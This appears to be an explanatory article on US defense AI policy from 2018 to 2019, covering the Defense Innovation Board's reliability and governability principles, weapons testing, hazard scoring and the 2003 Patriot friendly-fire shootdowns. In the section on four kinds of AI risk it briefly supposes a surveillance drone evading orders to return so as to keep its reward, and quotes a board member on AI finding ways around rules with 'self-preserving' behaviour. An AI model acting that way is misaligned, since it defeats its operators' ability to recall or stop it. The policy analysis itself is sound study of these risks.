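# Reliability and governability principles in US defense AI policy, 2018 to 2019

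## What were the 2018 AI strategy and the 2019 AI principles?

The 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy was the US military's plan for bringing AI into its combat forces, logistics and offices. The 2019 AI principles were five ethical rules for that effort, proposed by the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the department. Two of the five concern safety. A "reliable" system has a defined range of uses and passes tests within it. A "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can stop it when it misbehaves. The department adopted all five in amended wording in February 2020.

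### Who could set policy

The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, runs the US armed forces under a civilian Secretary of Defense. The administration has called it the Department of War since 2025, but the older name applies to the events of 2018 to 2020. The Secretary and senior officials acting on the Secretary's behalf set policy for the whole department.

The staff of Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center within the department in June 2018 to lead planning, oversight, ethics and safety work on AI, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) describes two early pilots, one to predict when equipment would need maintenance and one to help with disaster relief, for instance by finding wildfire lines in aerial imagery.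 The center had received less than $90 million by then. It also had to vet any AI project in the department that cost more than $15 million, which gave it some power over the armed services. It still did not set department-wide policy, and the board later advised it to recommend to the Secretary whatever policy documents would make the principles last.

The Defense Innovation Board advised the Department of Defense but had no power to make decisions for it. The board dates from the Obama administration, and its members included academics and executives from Google, Facebook and Microsoft (Defense Daily, 2019). Its chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said of the principles, "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy" (FedScoop, *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*). The department tended to listen, though, and the Joint Artificial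 Intelligence Center grew at least partly out of an earlier recommendation by the board.

### From the strategy to the request for principles

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan approved the strategy in June 2018. The full text is classified. In July the department asked the board to start consultations on ethical principles for AI. According to Inside Defense, the board approved a plan on 10 October to spend nine months gathering views. The public first saw the strategy on 12 February 2019, when the department released a 17-page unclassified summary. In it, the department listed "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of the five parts of its approach and promised to state guiding principles, which the board had already been working on for seven months.

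Neither Deasy nor the AI center's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (not the deputy secretary of the same surname), planned to wait for the board's result. Deasy told reporters at the February briefing that the center could keep building while the board worked through "those big questions".

There is some dispute, mostly about Google, over why the department wanted principles in the summer of 2018. Project Maven was the Pentagon's best-known AI program, and Jack Shanahan had led it before moving to the new center. Its software helped analysts get through the video that surveillance aircraft collect. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018), a report for Congress, noted that the military was already using it to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria. About 4,000 employees of Google, which worked on the project under contract, signed a petition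 asking the company to stop. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract or develop AI for weapons.

Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, linked the principles directly to that revolt. According to Klare, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis requested them because the military needed Silicon Valley's engineers and its leaders feared more refusals. Klare also saw weaker pressure from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Klare himself took part in the board's consultations as a fellow of the Arms Control Association.

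Deasy and Jack Shanahan played the problem down, calling Google's withdrawal an exception. Deasy said there was no evidence that the department lost anything when a company declined to work with it. Yet the board's reasons for acting when it did included public trust and repairing the military's weakened ties with universities and industry. Inside Defense also found that employees at several technology companies still opposed defense work in October 2018. Klare's account is probably right about the main trigger, although it relies on timing and the department's obvious need for outside talent, and officials did not concede the point.

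Congress gave the work a legal basis in Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes military programs. The section called for one senior official to coordinate the department's AI activities. The role went to the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who had to work with others on ethical and legal policies for AI in military operations. The board described its project as support for this mandate. But President Trump signed the act in August 2018, a month after the board received the request, so the law explains the project's official standing better than its origin.

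Competition with China and Russia was behind all of this. The Chinese government had published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and within two months Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in the field would "rule the world". The Department of Defense warned in its strategy summary that Chinese and Russian investments threatened to erode American military advantages and destabilize the international order. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) contrasted the bluntness of this warning with Trump's executive order on AI, issued a day earlier, which did not mention China.

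Deasy cited rivalry as a reason to move quickly: "We do not have time to waste." The board saw it as a reason to adopt principles too, because few norms for military AI existed yet and what countries did in the next few years might decide whether those norms would be democratic or authoritarian.

### How the board wrote the principles

The board gave the job to its Science and Technology Subcommittee, its staff and one outside expert, Heather Roff. They held closed roundtables with specialists at three universities in 2019:

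- Harvard, on 22 January. A government shutdown had closed the office that prints the legally required notice of public meetings, so the board had to cancel the public session.
- Carnegie Mellon, on 13 March, with a public session the next day.
- Stanford, on 26 April, with a public session the day before. So many experts wanted to come that the board split the roundtable in two.

The Defense Innovation Board drew on more than 100 experts from inside and outside the government and almost 200 pages of public comments for its *AI Principles*. The supporting document lists participants including Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI; Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook; Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; and Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Retired generals, philosophers and lawyers also took part. The board said that participants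 did not necessarily endorse the outcome.

The department contributed separately through an informal working group, which met every month from August 2018. The group had members from roughly 25 defense organizations, including all the armed services and their legal branches, as well as representatives of partner countries. Later, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" the draft principles to see whether the military could accept them. The board wrote that their comments exposed operational difficulties that the principles might make worse, and it refined the text to avoid compromising "mission effectiveness". The board also tested the principles in a tabletop exercise based on realistic policy scenarios and in a classified "red team" session, where participants looked for weaknesses using current intelligence about AI in warfare.

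The order of these steps affected who could influence the wording. By the board's account, its team began writing only after the university sessions. Most outside experts therefore gave their views before there was a draft to criticize, while the officers had one to read, although outside specialists did review the supporting document.

The team cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. The Defense Innovation Board met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019 to vote on them. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list twelve voting members, five of them on the telephone. After a debate about the off switch and a late change to the fifth principle, all voted in favor.

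### The five principles

The final text of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* covers combat and non-combat systems alike. In plain words, the board wanted the department's use of AI to be:

1. Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and answer for how the department develops and uses AI, and for what comes of it.
2. Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
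3. Traceable: technical experts understand how a system works and how its makers built it, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
4. Reliable: each system has an explicit domain of use, meaning the tasks and conditions it is for, and the department tests and assures its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as the system exists.
5. Governable: each system can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and a human or an automatic mechanism can disengage it (take it off a task) or deactivate it (turn it off) if it shows unintended behavior.

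The Defense Innovation Board presented its AI principles as goals and conceded that no organization had solved all the problems they contain. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), members meant the principles to cover only new questions that the department's existing ethics framework, including the law of war, might leave open. Twelve recommendations on matters such as training, research and testing accompanied the principles.

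The board defined AI broadly, including older rule-based programs as well as machine learning, in which a system derives its own procedures from data. It also distinguished AI from autonomy, since a weapon can select and attack targets on its own without AI. The board expected that most military AI would have nothing to do with lethal force.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper received the proposal. The Department of Defense adopted an amended version the following February and assigned the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate its implementation, according to the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

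### Four kinds of AI risk

How much protection the reliable and governable principles can offer depends on what might go wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on 11 February 2019, a day before the strategy's summary, Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that most analysts sorted the dangers into accidents and misuse. They argued for a third category, structural risk. A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its "mistakes" category corresponds roughly to accidents in the narrow sense.

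An accident in that sense is a system's failure to do what its designers and users intended. The board noted that image-recognition software can confuse a turtle with a rifle, an error no small child would make. If a targeting program similarly mistook a farm tractor for an armored vehicle, it could cause what the military calls an unintended engagement, an attack on something that nobody meant to attack.

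A person with bad aims can misuse an AI system that works correctly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention drones that can navigate and recognize targets by themselves, which an armed group could turn into mobile bombs.

Misalignment means that a system competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers or users intended. Suppose engineers train a surveillance drone by rewarding it for every minute it keeps a target in view. It might learn to evade orders to return, because returning ends the reward, while still flying and tracking perfectly well. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, described similar behavior at the October 2019 meeting. He said that in his experience AI systems found "very tricky ways around the rules", and that some of the resulting behavior was "kind of self-preserving".

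In 2019 most people would have classed the drone case as an accident, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined accidents as harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". The DeepMind paper separates mistakes from misalignment because it groups dangers by what helps against them. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce mistakes when there is no adversary. For misalignment, the paper starts with good oversight of the system.

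Structural risk comes from the situation that AI creates between actors, even if every machine works and nobody misuses one. The standard military example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI made missile submarines much easier to find, a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, before it lost its submarines, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI system.

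One event can belong to more than one of these categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If such a weapon then attacked the wrong target, that would be an accident, but the United States would have accepted the risk because of competition.

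## How did the Pentagon guard against misbehaving weapons before 2018?

The US military had weapons that could fire without a human command decades before it had AI principles. It guarded against accidents mainly by testing the weapons. Engineers also scored each weapon's hazards under a common safety standard, and in 2012 the Department of Defense added a policy for autonomous weapons. Testing caught many faults before troops depended on the equipment, but it did not stop the Army's Patriot missile system from shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killing three airmen.

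### From requirement to fielding

The department buys a weapon in stages, and officials must approve the move from one stage to the next. The Defense Innovation Board, which saw the existing test procedures as "a robust foundation" for AI, described the process in an appendix to its principles and admitted that it could be "byzantine in application". In outline, it ran like this:

1. **Requirements.** A military organization describes a need and what a system would have to do to meet it. Officials compare the alternatives and plan the tests. For an AI system, the planners also have to know where its data will come from and which actions it may and may not take.
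2. **Prototypes.** Contractors build early versions so that officials can find out whether the requirements are achievable, affordable and testable.
3. **Developmental tests.** Engineers check the product against its specification while they can still change the design. Most of the hardware and software work happens at this stage, and the armed services run their first operational tests before it ends.
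4. **Operational tests.** Ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A limited deployment often supplies the equipment.
5. **Live-fire tests.** For a tank or an aircraft, testers fire realistic munitions at it to learn whether it and its crew would survive. For a missile, they fire it at a real target and measure the damage. Not every system needs this step.
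6. **The decision to field.** Officials approve full production or full deployment. The service then maintains and upgrades the system, sometimes for decades, until it disposes of it.

Developmental tests mostly verify a system, which means checking it against its specification. Operational tests come closer to validation, which means checking it against what users need. *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, gives the two standards that operational testers applied. An "effective" system accomplishes its mission when representative troops use it against the expected threat. A "suitable" system is one that troops can keep using in the field, a standard that covers reliability, maintenance and safety.

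A weapon can pass technical tests and still fail when soldiers use it. The Army made more than 50 design changes to its Javelin antitank missile after the first operational test in 1993, and argued that technical tests were enough to show that the new version was fit for combat. The Pentagon's operational test office insisted on more testing. When soldiers carried the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, some failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed external pin and wiring assembly, which the Army then redesigned.

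### Why Congress created a separate test office

The office that insisted on the Javelin test was created in 1983. Before then, the people who oversaw operational testing belonged to the same community that developed and bought the weapons. Congress received reports of conflicts of interest, weak tests and new equipment that performed poorly in the field.

In June 1983 GAO told a Senate hearing that testing had improved since the early 1970s but still had problems. The auditors worried that officials were neglecting test results because a program had high priority, responded to an urgent threat or had influential supporters. The Defense Department also sent Congress summary sheets that left out results, conclusions and known weaknesses. GAO backed a bill to create an independent director of operational testing, and Congress established the office that year.

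The President appoints the director of the Pentagon's operational testing office, known as DOT&E, and the Senate confirms the appointment. By law, the director sends reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The office approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons. Before full production begins, it reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon was effective and suitable.

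GAO studied 13 weapons in 1997 and concluded that the office had made testing more thorough and more realistic. The Air Force, for example, wanted to postpone a mass parachute drop from C-17 transport planes flying in close formation until after the production decision. The office forced the test, which showed that turbulence behind the planes could make parachutes collapse. The office also had the Army run its new Longbow Apache helicopters through the same exercises as the older model, and the older helicopters had 34 instances of friendly fire while the new ones had none.

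The office could tell Congress that a weapon had failed, but it could not stop the department from buying it. GAO warned that the office could not guarantee that weapons already in the field were safe. Officials in the armed services disputed whether the office could demand further tests once full production had begun. That authority matters a good deal for software that engineers keep changing.

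The services often saw the extra tests as a waste of time and money. In 1993 an advisory panel on acquisition law accused the office of unnecessary oversight, and a year later the department proposed legislation to reduce the office's authority. GAO objected that the proposal addressed "perceived rather than documented problems", and the proposal failed.

### How engineers scored a hazard

System safety engineering starts before testing, because a test can only reveal failures that happen during it. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone and try to design them out. The department's standard method is *MIL-STD-882E*, the 2012 edition of a standard that dates back to the 1960s. Gill (2012), in a conference talk also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, broke the method into eight steps. Engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, choose countermeasures, apply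 them and verify that they work. Officials then formally accept the remaining risk, and the program tracks it for the rest of the system's life.

Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million. At the bottom of the scale, a negligible one could cost less than $100,000 or cause an injury that does not lead to a lost day of work. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, and the 2012 edition added a level for hazards that engineers have eliminated altogether. The two ratings together give the risk:

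| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose an air-defense battery's computer might mistake a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile and fire at it. The aircraft's crew would probably die, so the hazard is catastrophic. If the engineers think the mistake will likely happen sometime in the battery's life, its probability is "occasional" and the risk is high.

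They might then require a second radar to confirm the track before any launch. If they conclude from analysis and tests that the mistake is now unlikely but still possible, they lower the probability to "remote" and the risk to "serious." The severity stays the same because the missile would be just as deadly. The program can make further changes or ask a senior official to accept the remaining risk, with greater risks requiring more senior officials.

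Software fits this scheme badly. Metal parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return, and nobody may know how often they will. Under the standard, engineers therefore do not rely on severity and probability alone for software. They combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, in five categories:

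- **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can step in in time to prevent an accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the hardware, but there is time for an independent safeguard or a person to intervene.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues a command that something or someone else must complete, or independent backups cover its errors.
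- **Influential:** the software supplies information that a person uses to make a decision.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety.

Battery software that launches unless the crew stops it would probably count as semi-autonomous. Because it could cause catastrophic harm, it falls into the most demanding class, and engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. If an operator had to complete each launch, the software might drop a category, and the standard would no longer require engineers to analyze the code.

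This grade sets how much work the engineers must do and is not an estimate of how often the software will go wrong. It also depends on the assumption that the operator is an independent check on the computer, but an operator who approves whatever it recommends provides little independent checking.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a system of radars, computers and launchers that defends an area against aircraft and missiles. The Army first fielded it in 1984. Its computer follows rules that programmers wrote and does not learn from data, but the Defense Innovation Board's broad definition of AI would arguably cover it.

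In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorize each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought near-total automation made sense for Safeguard, but Patriot operates lower, in crowded skies where the computer can more easily mistake one thing for another. Early studies found Patriot's logic too "brittle", or unreliable in ambiguous situations, to fight aircraft automatically. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

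In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to direct each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with Patriot after the war. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of this kind of automation, but it had no effect.

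The first shootdown came late on 22 March 2003, early the next morning in Kuwait, as a British Tornado was descending toward its base after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

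The computer's rules for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on many types from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado fit the rules. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the plane's path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their drills had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

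The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. Nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the airmen got no cockpit warning of it.

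According to the British account, people decided to launch, and they acted within their rules of engagement. Before they decided, the automated system had given them a wrong answer and made it seem urgent.

Two days later a Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16 south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

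After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check without giving up the automatic mode by having crews keep their launchers on standby. The computer could pick a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April this arrangement contributed to the second shootdown. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

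The interceptor flew toward a nonexistent missile, switched on its seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft.

### Whose failure was it?

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, finding that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. A military investigation also traced White's death to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold "these young men responsible".

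Hawley also thought the reprimand unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Reporting by Robert Riggs of CBS-11 News (2004), who had traveled with a Patriot battery during the war, supports him. Riggs found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, which would leave an operator who saw only the false track with little information to judge by.

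The Defense Science Board (2005), another committee of outside advisers to the department, looked beyond the individual crews. Its task force judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success overall. Crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage. The task force attributed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft to a chain of failures. The encrypted IFF worked very poorly, and air-defense systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's "largely automatic" operation also suited heavy missile attacks rather than the war the crews were fighting.

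The task force reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, compared with nine missile engagements, while some 60 Patriot units monitored the airspace. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Even one error per million observations would be expected to produce two or three mistakes. A field test with a few hundred friendly flights would almost certainly miss an error that rare.

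The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, sharing more information between systems and giving operators more control. Hawley agreed that crews had trusted the machine too much, but he was much less hopeful about using people as the safeguard, because people are bad at watching a system that nearly always works and then taking over within seconds. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

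Hawley argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He wanted crews to practice on hard cases instead of rote drills, so that they would learn by experience when to doubt the system. He also wanted developers to try designs on expert users early enough to change them. The events of 2 April support him on at least one point, because the extra human step added after the Tornado incident failed when the officer using it misjudged or forgot what the machine would do next.

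Poor testing does not explain all of this, because testing had given at least some warning of the danger, even if it could not have predicted the particular accidents. Training exercises had exposed the IFF problems many times, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix them properly. Hawley says that operational tests after the Gulf War had produced some of the same kinds of incidents, and that the Army did not act on them.

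In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames the way the military buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, contractors build to them, and troops try the product near the end. By then a basic change costs too much. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. User tests had exposed the problem, but the Army had already spent the money, and it fielded the panel anyway.

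Ding also cites a worse Patriot failure, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, when a timing error built up in a computer that had run too long without a restart. The battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not hurried to deliver it because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Ding's account of Patriot leans partly on Hawley's recollections, so it is not fully independent evidence. But the Dhahran case supports the argument without him, because the engineers understood their software and misjudged how soldiers would use it.

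After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. That made another mistake much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley thought the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The Army later added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the computer's identifications, but it did not make training much longer. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

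### The 2012 policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy by any country on such weapons. The department amended it in May 2017, and that version was in force when work on the AI principles began. A new directive replaced it in 2023.

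The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, although it may find and track them and choose when to fire. The directive did not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

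DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, was meant to minimize "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, including attacks that did unacceptable harm to bystanders. Safety engineers also score hazards by probability and consequences.

The department defined failure broadly. A weapon failed if it lost or seemed to lose some intended function, or if it could not perform as its designers intended. The listed causes included coding errors, malfunctions, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, enemy jamming or hacking, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Tornado shootdown would fit this definition in several ways.

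Most of the safeguards applied to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike:

- **Testing.** Each weapon had to go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests, so that it would work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Testers also had to look for unanticipated behavior that might emerge in a complex environment.
- **Retesting.** After any later change, engineers had to rerun software tests to check that critical safety features still worked. If the change created a new operating state, they had to test the weapon's behavior in that state too.
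- **Interfaces.** Trained operators had to be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- **Ending an attack.** A weapon had to complete an engagement in the time its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to stop or ask a person for further instructions.
- **Lost contact.** A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle could not start choosing its own targets if its communications failed.

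The directive is best known for a different requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department did not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

Some weapons also needed special review and approval from the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. These officials reviewed each weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They had to be satisfied with the test plans, safety features and legal position at the first review, and with the test results and the crews' training at the second. If the military need was urgent, they could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive everything except the legal review.

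Many weapons were exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that used only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. Autonomous weapons under human supervision were also exempt if they defended a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they did not select people as targets. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield against missiles would seem to fall under that exemption, even in automatic mode, but the ordinary rules on testing and interfaces would still apply to it.

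### Did Patriot shape the directive?

The directive reads as if it was written with the 2003 shootdowns in mind. Its concerns included confusing controls, unrealistic tests, poorly prepared crews and weapons that carry on when they should stop, all of which had come up in the Patriot inquiries. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023). He later wrote the preface to Hawley's report, where he called the lessons from Patriot vital for understanding automation in lethal weapons.

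But the preface dates from 2017, and neither Scharre nor Hawley says in that report that the shootdowns prompted the policy. The directive does not mention Patriot, and some of its ideas were older than the accidents. Hawley compared the directive to a law from the 1980s that barred certain missile defenses from opening fire without a human decision. He thought such requirements had made little difference to how the Army built or used air defenses. In practice, he wrote, officials could consider them met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

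The drafters very likely knew about the Patriot shootdowns, the military's most prominent recent accidents with an automated weapon. The shootdowns probably influenced the rules on interfaces, testing and training, though the published record does not prove it. The department still did not require the senior review for defensive weapons like Patriot.

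## What did the 2018 strategy say about AI safety?

In its 2018 strategy, the Department of Defense treated AI safety mostly as a matter for research and testing. It promised to fund research on making AI less prone to accidents and unexpected behavior, to find new ways of testing it, and to talk with other countries about using it safely. In the public summary, it gave no deadlines or measurable targets for this work and wrote far more about adopting AI quickly.

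The full strategy is classified Secret, so most conclusions about it have to rest on the summary. However, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Government Accountability Office report, assessed the full strategy and the summary together. It found a list of AI-related risks but no account of how the department would reduce or respond to them. The classified pages therefore seem unlikely to contain a detailed safety plan, although the report assessed the strategy against the general features of a good strategy and did not judge its technical content.

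### The promises

The section "Leading in military ethics and AI safety" takes up little more than a page near the end of the summary. It starts with a promise to develop AI principles, a task the Defense Innovation Board already had. The Department of Defense cited Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, as an example of existing guidance.

The department would also fund research into AI that was less prone to accidents, unexpected behavior and bias, and that could resist hacking and "adversarial spoofing", which means feeding a system input designed to fool it. A month after the summary came out, Peter Highnam gave senators two examples of spoofing. He was deputy director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the department's more speculative research. In the first example, from the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial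 Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), image software recognized a panda, but identified it as a gibbon with high certainty after someone added a little digital noise to the picture. A person would still see a panda. In the second, a small sticker made a trained system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Highnam said that these systems "tend to have unexpected failure modes" and that AI did not yet have an engineering discipline. The department could not simply require more predictable behavior in a contract, because nobody knew how to deliver it reliably.

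The department also promised to keep funding "explainable AI", software that shows people the basis for its output, so that they could "appropriately trust" it. Patriot crews had trusted their computer too much, but people can also trust a system too little. Larry Lewis, who worked at CNA, a research organization that advises the military, wrote in *AI Safety* (2019), a report for the Navy, that some troops in Iraq and Afghanistan kept using inferior equipment because they knew it better. He also described an experiment in which 40 people watched a guide robot lead them the wrong way or turn in circles, and then all followed it in what seemed to be an emergency. An explanation might help an analyst who has an hour to study an image, but it would probably help less when a crew has a minute to decide whether to fire.

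The department said it would "pioneer and share novel approaches" to testing, but did not explain in the summary what was wrong with existing methods. One reason, according to Lewis, is that a machine-learning program fits a curve to its data in so many dimensions that people cannot picture the result, so the military would have to change how it tests and certifies such software.

The last commitments concerned other countries. The department wanted open discussion of AI safety research to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". For instance, if a rival's officers know how an American patrol drone behaves when it loses its signal, they are less likely to mistake a fault for an attack. The department also said it would advocate military AI guidelines for all countries in talks with other armed forces, companies and universities. It did not propose a treaty or a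 way to check whether other countries complied.

Finally, it presented AI itself as a safety measure, since better information could help commanders avoid killing civilians.

### Emergent effects

In the paragraph on research, the department said it would consider "emergent effects" that arise when two or more systems interact. Nobody would predict these effects from studying each system alone.

The usual example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. High-speed trading programs were passing falling securities among themselves. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania notes that the definitive cause is still unclear and that technical glitches made the crash worse. It still draws the military lesson that reactions that look rational individually can together lead to disaster. Paul Scharre warned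 of a "flash war" in an article that CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, republished in part. Stock market regulators can halt trading when a price moves too fast, but nobody has the power to halt fighting on a battlefield in the same way.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drones. The first navy's drones fly toward any unknown aircraft to identify it. The second navy's drones switch on a targeting radar when something flies toward them. The first navy's drones treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack and shoot. Each rule is defensible, and each drone could pass every test its owner set, but the drones might still start fighting within seconds of their first meeting.

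Testers could find this problem only by running the two kinds of drone together, and neither navy has access to the other's software. Even a military's own systems are hard to test this way, because twenty systems make 190 possible pairs, and larger combinations add more. The department was right to raise emergent effects, but it promised only to "consider" them, a weaker commitment than its promises to fund research on accidents and pioneer new tests.

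### Did the department plan for the long term?

The safety section opens with a commitment to "both near- and long-term AI safety", but nothing after that is clearly about the long term. Researchers at the time usually used "long-term AI safety" to refer to whether people could keep control of future systems far more capable than those of 2018. The department did not discuss such systems in the summary, or the possibility that one might competently pursue the wrong goal.

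The department did not argue that work on explanation and testing would carry over to later systems, though some of it probably would. When it wrote about the long term elsewhere in the summary, it mostly meant steady research money for universities and the work of agencies such as DARPA.

A month later, Lieutenant General Shanahan (2019) repeated the commitment to "both short-term and long-term AI safety" in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written statement to the Senate. The only action he named in support of it was helping the Defense Innovation Board with its principles. His center would concentrate on near-term projects and leave longer-term research to others.

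Lewis was more explicit and set aside "general AI", a machine that can learn and do a broad range of tasks as people can, because he thought it unlikely in the near future, "if ever". He said its risks belonged in a separate discussion, but he did not dismiss them. The department did not assign that discussion to anyone in its summary.

### Safety and speed

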